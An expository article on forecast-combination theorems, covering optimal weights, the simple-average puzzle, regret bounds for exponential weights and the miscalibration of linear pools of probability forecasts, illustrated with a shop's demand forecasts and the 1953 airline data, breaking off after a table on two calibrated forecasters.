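# Testing forecast-combination theorems on real data

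## What combining forecasts means, and what theorems assume about forecasters

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one. Central banks, retailers, energy companies and epidemiologists do it. Its modern theory dates from 1969, when Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each set's past errors. There are now many proofs that a combination is more accurate than some alternative under stated conditions.

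Suppose a shop has two forecasts of next month's demand for a product. A statistical model gives 100 units and the sales manager gives 120, so the shop averages them and orders 110. If demand is 108, the average misses by 2 units, the model by 8 and the manager by 12. If demand is 125, the average misses by 15 and the manager by only 5. A correct proof that averaging is more accurate doesn't rule out results like this. Whether the shop should expect to gain from averaging over many months depends on how closely its forecasters match the proof's assumptions, and on what the proof compares the average with.

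### The vocabulary of forecast error

Each forecast in a combination is a component forecast. A simple average gives every component the same weight, here one half. A point forecast is a single number, such as the manager's 120 units. A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 70% chance that demand will exceed 100 units, or spreads probability over all the possible values.

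The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a forecast of 100 followed by demand of 108 has an error of +8. Suppose the model's errors over the previous four months were +8, −4, +6 and −2, and the manager's were +10, 0, +4 and −2. Bias is the average error, which is +2 for the model and +3 for the manager, so both forecast too low on average. Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean, which is 26 for the model and 21 for the manager. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Both have an MSE of 30, which is 26 + 4 for the model and 21 + 9 for the manager.

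Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of errors move together. In the shop's record it is 0.90, which limits how much averaging can reduce the error. The average of the two forecasts has errors of +9, −2, +5 and −2 and an MSE of 28.5, only 5% below 30. If each forecast had kept its bias and variance but their errors had been uncorrelated, the average's MSE would have been 18.

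A forecaster who gives probabilities is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, out of ten months with a forecast 70% chance of demand above 100 units, about seven should have demand that high. Forecasts are sharper when they are more concentrated, whether or not they are right, so forecasts of 95% and 5% are sharper than forecasts of 60% and 40%. If demand exceeds 100 units in half of all months, a forecaster who always answers 50% is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide what to order.

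A score is proper if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting their true beliefs. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead would raise the expected score to 0.25.

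### The forecaster in the theorems

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of work, sets out the classical conditions. Each component forecast is unbiased, and the variances of the errors stay the same over time. Any weighted average whose weights sum to one is then also unbiased. The optimal weights minimise the combination's error variance, which is then no greater than that of the best component. This is an oracle result because calculating those weights requires the true variances and correlations of the errors. Practitioners have to estimate the weights from a finite record of past errors.

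Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, describe an idealised set-up in which each forecast equals the mean of the outcome, given the available information, plus noise specific to the forecaster. The outcome equals that same mean plus an unforeseeable shock. The expected squared error (MSE) of a combination is then the variance of the shock plus the variance of the weighted noise, and weighting can reduce only the noise. If the shock has a variance of 20 and each of two forecasters adds independent noise with a variance of 10, one forecaster alone has an MSE of 30 and the average has an MSE of 25. If the two forecasters' noise has a correlation of 0.8, the average has an MSE of 29.

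Elliott and Liao assume that the variances and correlations of the noise are constant, though they grant that real errors may be heteroscedastic, meaning that their variance changes. They chose this assumption deliberately because it is the most favourable case for estimating weights by regression and the least favourable for the simple average, the method they set out to explain.

Some versions of the theory also assume a particular distribution for the errors. *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) tests methods on forecasts of gross national product from four econometric models, one of which treats the errors as jointly normal, making very large errors extremely rare. For probability forecasts, the theory usually assumes calibration instead of unbiasedness. Theorems often also assume, without saying so, that every forecaster gives a forecast every time and that the outcome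 is not revised after it first appears.

Theorems from online learning, the study of rules that update as data arrive, assume much less about the forecasts. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, points out that classical theory restricts the forecasts' bias and covariances, while the online theorems restrict only the losses, or penalties for error. But they offer a different guarantee, a limit on regret, which is the gap between the accumulated loss of the combination and that of the best component in hindsight. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to combine a fixed forecast with two corrected versions of it. The paper notes that the guarantee is asymptotic, so the small losses observed in its worst cases are measurements and do not follow from the theorem.

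### What operational records contain instead

| The theorems assume | Operational records contain |
|---|---|
| Unbiased or calibrated forecasts | Bias, often in the same direction for every component |
| Constant error variance | Calm periods and turbulent ones |
| Errors with a normal distribution | Heavy tails: occasional enormous misses |
| A stable process behind the data | Structural breaks, after which old patterns no longer hold |
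| Errors unrelated from one period to the next | Serial correlation: runs of similar errors |
| Forecasters with known, useful differences | Near-duplicates |
| A complete panel | Forecasters who enter, leave and skip rounds |
| Outcomes available at once | Outcomes that arrive after the next forecast is due |
| Final outcomes | Provisional figures and later revisions |

Bias can do more damage than its size suggests, because the standard formula for optimal weights uses only variances and correlations. In the shop's four-month record, the formula gives all the weight to the manager and none to the model, for an MSE of 30. The simple average does better, with an MSE of 28.5. If the shop first corrects both forecasters for their past bias, the ranking reverses, with an MSE of 21 for the manager alone and 22.25 for the average. That correction is worth making only while the bias stays the same.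 If all the component forecasts are biased in the same direction, no set of non-negative weights that sum to one can remove the combination's bias.

Heavy tails matter because squaring magnifies large errors. One month with an error of 40 adds as much to a squared-error record as sixteen months with errors of 10, so a single bad month can determine the estimated weights for years. Structural breaks can change which forecaster deserves the weight. *Forecast Combinations* (Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann, 2010) notes that people who answer surveys can adjust quickly to a shift in the economy, whereas a model with constant parameters takes longer. A record from before the shift may then favour the wrong forecaster. The obvious remedy is to estimate weights from recent data only, but Wang and colleagues warn that too short a window makes the weights noisy.

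Serial correlation in forecast errors seems to be common, though not always strong. Kim and colleagues found it in every run of one trained forecasting model on each of five standard benchmark datasets, but it was strong only in the weather data. Serial correlation matters because twelve monthly errors that all result from one misjudgement in January provide far less information about a forecaster than twelve independent errors.

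The evidence on near-duplicates is firmer. Elliott and Liao used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has run quarterly since 1968, and compared every pair of forecasters who had both predicted real GDP in at least 40 of the same quarters. Every pair had positively correlated errors, most of them strongly, and the two forecasters in a pair usually had similar error variances. This held even after Elliott and Liao tried to remove the shocks that affected all forecasters. They estimated those shocks with a very simple time-series model, so the exact correlations are rough, but the raw errors were even more alike. Wang and colleagues give the likely reason, which is that forecasters draw on overlapping information and use similar methods. Their forecasts therefore rarely fall on opposite sides of the actual value the way they do in the shop's month of 108 units.

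The condition of 40 shared quarters is needed because forecasters come and go, and nobody can measure the correlation between two forecasters who never answered the same survey. Aiolfi and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they weighted survey forecasters by past accuracy, and included only those with at least ten consecutive observations in common. Such rules keep the calculations sound, but they also exclude newcomers and irregular respondents, whose forecasts a real-time user might have wanted.

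Outcomes can arrive late, and they can be revised after they arrive. A forecast made in January for the following January can't be scored for a year, and by then eleven more monthly forecasts are waiting. Kim and colleagues studied the effect of revision using the day-ahead forecasts of electricity load that grid operators publish for seven European market zones. Provisional figures for actual load come out first, and settled figures follow. When their correction methods learned from the provisional figures, the combination beat the published forecast in all seven zones when scored against provisional figures, but in only four when scored against settled ones. The corrected forecasts had picked up a shared bias from the provisional data, which reweighting could not remove. Learning from settled figures, with a delay of either zero or thirty days, restored the gain in all seven zones. Those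 delays may make the remedy look better than it would be in practice, since Kim and colleagues say that settled figures typically arrive months later.

### More accurate than what?

A theorem about combination may concern any of four rivals, and a good many disputes come from mixing them up.

The easiest benchmark to beat is the average component, which is the accuracy the shop would expect if it picked one of its forecasters at random. Under squared error, the simple average of the forecasts never does worse than this in any month, whatever the forecasters' biases and correlations. In the month of 125 units, the squared errors are 625 for the model and 25 for the manager, which average 325, while the combination's squared error is 225. The guarantee is of little use to a shop that could have known to trust the manager.

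The best component is much harder to beat, and "best" can mean best in advance or best in hindsight. Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that empirical studies have often found combinations more accurate on average than the model that looked best in advance. The online theorems use the component that turns out best in hindsight, which is a stricter standard, and guarantee only that the combination will not fall far behind it. Bates and Granger argued that a discarded forecast nearly always holds useful information, either because it uses variables that the other ignores or because it assumes a different relationship between the variables. In the second case, they added, a combination does not necessarily improve on the better forecast.

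The simple average is the usual benchmark for estimated weights. Elliott and Liao formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and compared the two methods on real GDP. Estimated weights always did better on the data used to fit them, as they must by construction. On new data, the simple average did better in about half the groups. These are far from 6,648 separate tests because many groups share members and quarters, but the result is still poor given the effort of estimating weights.

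The most demanding benchmark for a combined forecast is the best fixed set of weights, which nobody knows in advance. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) separates "combining for adaptation", which aims to match the best component, from "combining for improvement", which aims to match the best weights. It draws on earlier results by Yuhong Yang, a coauthor, about the unavoidable extra error that comes with each aim. With K components and T periods, the extra error from trying to match the best component grows in proportion to log(K)/T. For the best weights, it grows in proportion to K·log(1 + T/K)/T when T is larger than K². With ten components and 200 periods, these formulas give about 0.012 and 0.15. They leave out constants, so the ratio of thirteen is only a rough guide, but trying to match the best weights clearly adds more error. Qian and colleagues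 conclude that comparing methods without asking which aim is realistic for the data at hand can be "grossly misleading".

How much learned weights seem to add to a combined forecast can depend heavily on the baseline. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts by combining two classical families of time-series model, and tests it on a large public archive of series. The network beat the versions built on one family alone on almost all the datasets and measures, but it beat an equal-weight average of those two versions in roughly 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

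### The forecast combination puzzle

In many studies, the simple average does as well as or better than estimated weights, even though estimated weights are meant to approximate the optimal ones, which by definition cannot do worse than equal weights. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, a review with a bibliography of more than 200 items, asked why the simple average works so well and when other methods work better. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, named this finding the forecast combination puzzle.

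Stock and Watson remarked that their result is hard to explain with theory for a stationary environment, one whose statistical properties do not change. This suggests that the theory's idealised forecaster is part of the problem. Estimation error is the most popular explanation and probably a large part of the answer, but Elliott and Liao observe that it works only if optimal weights offered little gain to begin with.

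The puzzle also depends on which forecasts are in the pool. Qian and colleagues point out that researchers have usually screened forecasts before averaging them, so few bad ones drag the average down, and that researchers may be less likely to write about the simple average when it does badly. Aiolfi and colleagues add that the puzzle will disappear if poor forecasts dominate the pool. If the shop takes a simple average of the forecasts from its model, its manager and three forecasters who always predict zero, it will order 44 units.

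## Theorems about averaging point forecasts

For any point forecasts and any outcome, the squared error of the simple average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the simple average. This theorem requires no assumptions about bias, variance or correlation, so it holds even for a shop that averages its two forecasts with those of three forecasters who always predict zero.

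### An identity that holds on any data

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasting by groups of agents, includes a short proof. Let y be the outcome, fᵢ the forecast of component i, and f̄ the simple average of the forecasts.

fᵢ − y = (f̄ − y) + (fᵢ − f̄)

average of (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The second line comes from squaring the first and averaging over the components. Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(f̄ − y)(fᵢ − f̄), but its average is zero because the components' deviations from their average sum to zero. Moving the spread to the other side gives the identity, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the same result for any weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one.

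Suppose the shop averages five forecasts of 100, 120, 0, 0 and 0, orders 44 units, and demand is 108. The forecasts have an average squared error of 7,040 and a variance of 2,944 around their mean, so the squared error of the simple average is the difference, 4,096. This is much lower than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, but the shop is still 64 units short.

The spread depends only on the forecasts, so the shop knows its gain over the average component before demand comes in. With forecasts of 100 and 120, the gain is 100 whether demand turns out to be 108 or 125. The shop can't know in advance whether the average will also beat the better forecast, because that happens only when the outcome falls between the two forecasts and the larger miss is less than three times the smaller. Demand of 108 meets both conditions, with misses of 8 and 12. Demand of 125 lies above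 both forecasts, so the manager's 120 beats the average.

Making a pool more diverse can increase the squared error of the combination, because the average squared error of the components can rise by more than the spread. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the social scientist Scott Page for arguing that a pool should be as diverse as possible because a larger spread means a larger subtraction. It gives an example in which the spread more than triples while the squared error grows more than fortyfold. If the shop's manager forecasts 160 instead of 120 and demand is 108, the spread rises from 100 to 900, but the average squared error of the components rises from 104 to 1,384, so the squared error of the combination rises from 4 to 484.

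Over many periods, the gain from averaging depends on how much of their error the forecasters share. Suppose J forecasters all have bias b and error variance σ², and every pair has error correlation ρ. The MSE of their simple average is then b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. With a bias of 2, a variance of 25 and a correlation of 0.5, one forecaster has an MSE of 29 and the average of ten has 17.75. Adding more forecasters of the same kind cannot bring it below 16.5.

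The guarantee that a combination does no worse than its average component holds for squared error and any other convex loss, where the loss at the midpoint between two forecasts never exceeds the average of their two losses. Absolute error is convex, but under it the combination may do no better than the average component. When demand is 125, the two forecasts miss by 25 and 5, which average 15, and the combination also misses by 15. The guarantee does not hold for losses that are not convex. If the shop cares only about being within 5 units and demand is 121, the manager's forecast is close enough, but the model's forecast and the average of the two are not.

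### The best weights for two forecasts

Beating the best component takes information about the errors, and Bates and Granger looked for it in the record of past forecasts. The derivation in *The Combination of Forecasts* starts from two unbiased forecasts. Let their error variances be σ₁² and σ₂², and let c be the covariance of the errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the first forecast has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the MSE of the combination is

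w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)c.

As w changes, this traces a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, where

w* = (σ₂² − c) / D, with D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c,

and the MSE there is (σ₁²σ₂² − c²) / D. The denominator D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts.

Subtracting the lowest MSE from σ₁² leaves (σ₁² − c)² / D, which cannot be negative. The same holds for σ₂², so the optimal combination is never worse than either forecast. It only matches the better forecast when c equals that forecast's error variance, as it does when the worse forecast is the better one plus unrelated noise. In the shop's four-month record, the covariance of the errors is 21, the same as the manager's error variance, so the formula gave the manager all the weight.

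Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, assume this special case. They take each model's deviation from the best model to be independent of the best model's own error, and conclude that no weighted combination can beat the best model. This follows from the assumption, but it doesn't apply to pools where a weaker model has information that the best one lacks.

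The table shows the optimal weights for two forecasts with error variances of 16 and 25.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the better forecast | Weight on the worse forecast | MSE with optimal weights | MSE of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 4.9 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 9.8 | 10.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 14.3 | 15.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 16.0 | 18.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 15.2 | 19.25 |

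At a correlation of 0.9, the worse forecast gets a negative weight because its errors follow the better forecast's so closely that subtracting some of it cancels part of the better forecast's error. This lowers the MSE by only 5% compared with the better forecast alone, and the gain depends on knowing the correlation accurately. If the true correlation is 0.8, weights of 1.4 and −0.4 give an MSE of 17.4, which is worse than using the better forecast alone.

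Practitioners often restrict the weights to avoid such results. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) describe the effects of the usual restrictions in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. If the weights don't sum to one, the error includes part of the outcome's level, along with any serial correlation in the outcome. If they sum to one and none is negative, the combined forecast stays within the range of the individual forecasts. This rules out the subtraction in the last row of the table and the errors that come from attempting it.

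For any number of forecasts, let Σ be the matrix with the error variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, and let ι be a column of ones. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, gives the optimal weights and their MSE as

w* = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι), with MSE = 1 / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι).

Chan and Pauwels show that with the optimal weights, every component's error has the same covariance with the combination's error. If one component had a lower covariance than the others, moving some weight to it would reduce the MSE. Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that regressing outcomes on forecasts gives the same weights if the coefficients have to sum to one. Adding a constant to the regression removes any stable bias.

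### When equal weights are optimal

With two forecasts, the optimal weight is one half whenever the error variances are equal, whatever the correlation. For larger pools, Elliott proves that the simple average is optimal if and only if every row of Σ has the same sum. Dividing a component's row sum by the number of components gives the covariance of its error with the error of the simple average. If the row sums are equal, the simple average therefore satisfies Chan and Pauwels's condition.

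Equal variances and equal correlations are sufficient for this but not necessary. Here is an error covariance matrix for three forecasters of unequal accuracy.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Forecaster B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Forecaster C | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

C's error variance is 50% higher than A's, but the best weights still give C an equal share because its errors are less correlated with the others'. The simple average has an MSE of 3, against 4 for A alone, and no other weights that sum to one do better. Weighting the three forecasts by accuracy alone would give a higher MSE than weighting them equally.

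Elliott points out that many matrices satisfy the condition, and that the gain from optimal weights should also be small for matrices close to them. The gain also shrinks as the pool grows if each forecaster's error is a shock common to all plus noise with no common factor, because the MSEs of the simple average and the optimal combination both approach the variance of the shock. Suppose the shock has variance 20 and the forecasters' noise is independent, with variance 5 for half of them and 15 for the other half. With two forecasters, the optimal weights give an MSE of 23.75 and the simple average gives 25. With ten, the MSEs are 20.75 and 21.

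### The airline forecasts of 1953

Bates and Granger's example shows that the optimum can add little. It uses two sets of forecasts of monthly passenger miles flown in 1953. One came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, and the other from the Box-Jenkins method, which fits a model of how each value depends on earlier ones. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the forecast errors.

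| Month | Exponential smoothing | Box-Jenkins | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| February | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| March | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| April | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| May | 3 | −9 | −3 |
| June | −17 | −22 | −19.5 |
| July | −24 | 10 | −7 |
| August | −16 | 2 | −7 |
| September | −12 | −11 | −11.5 |
| October | −9 | −10 | −9.5 |
| November | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| December | −13 | −7 | −10 |
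| **MSE** | **196** | **188** | **150** |

Both airline methods forecast too high on average, so the calculation uses mean squared errors (MSEs) in place of variances and the mean product of the two errors in place of the covariance. That mean product is 108, so the simple average has an MSE of (196 + 188 + 2 × 108) / 4 = 150, which is 20% below the MSE of the better method. In the shop's record, the same substitution moves the weights from all on the manager to one half each, which is the best the shop could have done without correcting the bias.

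The formula puts the best weight on exponential smoothing at about 0.475, which gives an MSE of 149.9. Even though this weight is chosen using the whole year's errors, it improves on the simple average by less than a tenth of one percent. The MSE at any weight w is about 149.9 + 168(w − 0.475)², so small departures from the best weight hardly matter, and every weight between 0 and 0.95 beats both original forecasts.

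The simple average was closer than both methods in only two months, February and July. Its advantage over the year came mostly from July, when errors of −24 and +10 largely cancelled. July accounts for 57% of the total spread between the two forecasts, and therefore of the gain over the average component. Without July, exponential smoothing would have had an MSE of 161.5, Box-Jenkins 195.6 and the simple average 159.2. The ranking of the two methods would have reversed, the simple average's gain over the better method would have fallen from 20% to about 1.5%, and the best weight on exponential smoothing would have moved to 0.72. Twelve months are enough to illustrate the formula but too few to give much evidence about which method deserves more weight.

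Liu and Vasnev found that adding half of the previous month's combined error to each combined forecast reduced the MSE to 103, a larger gain than from adjusting the weights.

### The no-harm argument

If the weights must sum to one, the weighted average of forecasts with the lowest expected loss can't have a higher expected loss than any single component. This can be shown without calculating any weights, because the possible averages include those that put all the weight on one forecast. The result holds for biased forecasts and for any loss function.

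Because the simple average uses fixed weights, it can be worse than the best individual forecast. With two forecasts whose errors are uncorrelated, this happens when one error variance is more than three times the other.

Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *TaiJi*, apply the argument to a weather system whose weights can change with the state of the atmosphere. Their family includes rules that pick whichever forecast is best in the current conditions, so the best rule in it can be better than the best single forecast overall. The shop can also switch between forecasts. Suppose the model has an MSE of 10 in ordinary months and 50 in holiday months, the manager has an MSE of 50 in ordinary months and 10 in holiday months, and the two kinds of month are equally common. Each alone has an MSE of 30, and a rule that uses the better forecast in each kind of month has an MSE of 10.

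Making the family larger cannot increase the loss of its best rule. This does not mean that a more flexible rule fitted to data will do better, because nobody can calculate the best rule without knowing the true distribution of the errors. Wang, Li and Wang therefore say that their trained system may fall short of the optimum and that its advantage has to be established by testing. They add that the guarantee applies only to the loss being minimised. They trained on absolute error, so they treat the system's gains in squared error as an empirical finding.

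Suppose the shop combines two forecasts using a weight ŵ estimated from past errors, and applies it to new months from the same distribution. Its expected squared error is the lowest MSE plus D(ŵ − w*)², by the same algebra that gave the U-shaped curve. The no-harm argument limits only the lowest MSE. The second term comes from error in estimating the weight, and it can be larger than the entire improvement that the optimal weight would give.

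An estimated weight therefore beats the simple average only if it is closer to the optimal weight than one half is. If the true optimum for the airline forecasts were 0.475, the estimate would have to fall between 0.45 and 0.50. Dropping one month from the record moved the estimate to 0.72. Elliott notes more generally that estimated weights minimise the MSE only in the limit, as the record grows. Liu and Vasnev similarly call their theorem about correcting combined forecasts an oracle result, and note that modelling and estimation errors may cancel some or all of the improvement.

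### Guarantees without a distribution

Regret bounds limit how far a combination can fall behind a benchmark. They don't assume that the errors have a distribution, and they hold for every possible sequence of forecasts and outcomes, including one that an opponent has chosen to make the combination do badly. The combination may still be poor if all the forecasters are poor.

The standard method is the exponential-weights rule. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, analyse it for convex losses between 0 and 1. The shop could scale its squared errors to this range by dividing them by the largest squared error it thinks possible.

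1. Give every forecaster the same weight.
2. Issue the weighted average of the forecasts.
3. When the outcome arrives, calculate each forecaster's loss.
4. Multiply each forecaster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.
5. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and return to step 2.

Suppose η is 2 and two forecasters have losses of 0.04 and 0.36 in the first period. Their weights go from 0.50 each to 0.65 and 0.35. If their losses in the second period are 0.25 and 0.01, the weights become 0.54 and 0.46. The weights depend only on each forecaster's total loss, which is now 0.29 for the first and 0.37 for the second.

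The learning rate η sets how quickly the weights respond. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) combines temperature forecasts at the French weather service and describes the two extremes. The rule becomes the simple average as η approaches zero, and as η grows very large it puts all the weight on whichever forecaster has the best record so far.

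The proof follows the sum of the weights before any rescaling, starting with a weight of 1 for each of N forecasters. After n periods, that sum is at least as large as the weight of the best forecaster, which is e^(−η × its total loss). The sum also shrinks every time the combination suffers a loss. In each period, it falls to at most e^(−η × the combination's loss + η²/8) times its previous value. This second step relies on convexity, the same property that lets an average do at least as well as its average component. The two limits can both hold only if the combination's total loss exceeds the best forecaster's by no more than

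ln(N)/η + ηn/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the weights shift too slowly away from bad forecasters, while a large η makes the second term large because the weights change too much after a single period. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln(N)/n), where it equals √((n/2) ln N). With 10 forecasters and 100 periods, η is about 0.43 and the bound on total excess loss is about 10.7, or 0.107 per period on average.

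This guarantee is weak for most practical purposes. If the ten forecasters had average losses between 0.15 and 0.20, any fixed set of weights would satisfy it, even one that gave the worst forecaster all the weight. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 11,500 periods, or 960 years of monthly forecasts.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no method can guarantee a tighter bound for every convex loss. The bound depends on the kind of loss, the benchmark, and whether the forecaster knows the number of periods in advance. The figures below are for ten forecasters and losses between 0 and 1.

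| Benchmark | Conditions | Bound on average excess loss, 100 periods | 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecaster | Any convex loss, number of periods known | 0.107 | 0.034 |
| Best forecaster | Any convex loss, number of periods unknown | 0.152 | 0.048 |
| Best forecaster | Squared error | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Best fixed weights | Squared error | 0.52 | 0.098 |

The second row uses a result from Chernov (2010), *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, in which the rule's learning rate falls over time. The third row uses squared error, whose curvature allows a constant learning rate of one half. The total excess loss is then at most 2 ln N, or about 4.6 for ten forecasters, regardless of the number of periods.

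The last row uses the strictest benchmark, the best fixed set of non-negative weights in hindsight. *AdaWeather* (2026), a paper on combining probabilistic weather forecasts, notes that this is a strictly harder target than the best forecaster, since giving one forecaster all the weight is also a fixed set of weights. After 100 periods, the bound is 0.52, which is almost uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1.

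All these figures grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. In the airline table, the largest squared error is 576. With two forecasters and twelve months, the general bound allows the exponential-weights rule an MSE up to 98 above that of Box-Jenkins, and the bound for squared error allows up to 67 above. The simple average had an MSE 38 below that of Box-Jenkins. The calculation also favors the bounds, because nobody could have known at the start of the year that the largest squared error would be 576.

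*When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) constructs a heavy-tailed case in which the expected largest squared error grows in proportion to the number of periods, so the guarantee per period never improves. The paper also gives a different algorithm whose total regret in the same case grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods. Neyman and Roughgarden's *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* shows, for one method of pooling probabilities, that some unbounded losses allow no useful guarantee without further assumptions.

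A rule with a weak guarantee can still perform well, because the bounds describe the worst possible sequence. Pfitzner and colleagues observe that the atmosphere "does not care about our predictions". For the same reason, they warn that the learning rate that minimises the bound can be too cautious in practice, so they use one that adapts to the losses. The combination may also beat every forecaster and so have negative regret, but the bounds don't guarantee this.

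The results can be sharper if we again make some assumptions about the data. In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li study the rule that always follows the current leader and a version of exponential weights. They assume that the losses come from a stable process and that the best forecaster's expected loss is lower than everyone else's by a fixed gap. The expected regret then stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of periods. The bound becomes looser as the gap narrows, so it is least informative for pools of forecasters who are about equally accurate, such as the professional forecasters in the US survey. The bounds also require the losses from all earlier rounds to be available when the weights are set. This is true of forecasts one step ahead if outcomes arrive promptly, but they say that longer horizons would need a separate analysis.

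## Theorems about combining probability forecasts

An average of unbiased point forecasts is still unbiased, but an average of calibrated probability forecasts is usually not calibrated. It is underconfident, meaning it lies too close to the base rate, the event's overall frequency. Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities, or of whole probability distributions, a linear pool. Much of the theory concerns how far the linear pool falls short and what could replace it.

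### Why the linear pool loses calibration

For two forecasters and a yes-or-no event, the proof takes a few lines. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p and q be the forecasters' probabilities, and let m be their simple average. Among all the cases in which a calibrated forecaster says 80%, y averages 0.8. The forecast times the outcome therefore has the same average as the square of the forecast. This holds for both p and q, so

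average of m·y = average of (p² + q²)/2.

If m were calibrated too, this would equal the average of m². But

average of m² = average of (p² + q²)/2 − average of (p − q)²/4.

The gap, the average of (p − q)²/4, is the spread from Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, and it is zero only if the two forecasters always agree. If they ever disagree, m varies too little for how closely it follows the outcome, so its high values tend to be too low and its low values too high.

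The same spread among forecasts that makes their average more accurate also makes it less calibrated. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, works out the size of the effect for the Brier score and many other proper scores. Every probability forecast implies an expected score. For example, a forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16 if the event's probability really is 80%. Suppose that each component's actual score matches, on average, the score that its forecasts imply. The linear pool's actual score is then better than the average component's by the average spread, while the score that its forecasts imply is worse by the same amount. The pool is therefore underconfident, because its actual score is better than its implied score by exactly twice the average spread.

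Hora proved in 2004 that a pool of two calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity is uncalibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting proved the same for yes-or-no events in 2010. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extended the result to any number of forecasts and any numerical outcome, and showed that the pooled distribution is always too wide. Their theorem applies to two or more calibrated forecasts, pooled with positive weights that sum to one, if any two of the forecasts differ at least some of the time. It requires no assumption about independence or the shape of the distributions.

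Their proof uses the share of a forecast distribution that lies below the outcome. Suppose the shop's model forecasts next month's demand as a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, and the manager's forecast has a mean of 120 and the same shape and standard deviation. If demand is 108, 84% of the model's distribution lies below it, but only 7% of the manager's. For a calibrated forecaster, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12.

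1. The linear pool's share is the weighted average of the components' shares. With equal weights it is 45% here.
2. An average of quantities that each have a variance of 1/12 cannot have a higher variance, and it has the same variance only if they are perfectly correlated.
3. If the shares were perfectly correlated and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would be identical, which contradicts the condition that the forecasts differ.
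4. The variance of the pool's share is therefore below 1/12. Outcomes land near the middle of the pooled distribution too often, so the distribution is too wide.

A linear pool of calibrated forecasts can be more accurate than any of them even though the pool itself is not calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who each knew one public fact and one private fact about the outcome. The linear pool was too wide, with a typical standard deviation of 1.94 against 1.73 to 1.79 for the individual forecasts, but it scored better than any of them on new data. Two adjusted pools scored better still. One narrowed each forecaster's distribution by about a fifth before averaging, and the other passed the pooled probabilities through a fitted curve.

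Calibration is the assumption that real forecasters are most likely to violate. In the 2011 version of *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan remark that probability forecasts are hardly ever ideal in practice, which limits how much theorems about ideal forecasts should determine the choice of method.

### Two forecasters who both say 80%

Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and each of two forecasters sees a signal that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecaster says 80% after a positive signal and 20% after a negative one, so both are calibrated. Suppose also that the signals are independent given the outcome, so one forecaster's mistakes don't make the other's more likely.

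| Forecasts | Share of cases | Linear pool | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One says 80%, the other 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both say 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

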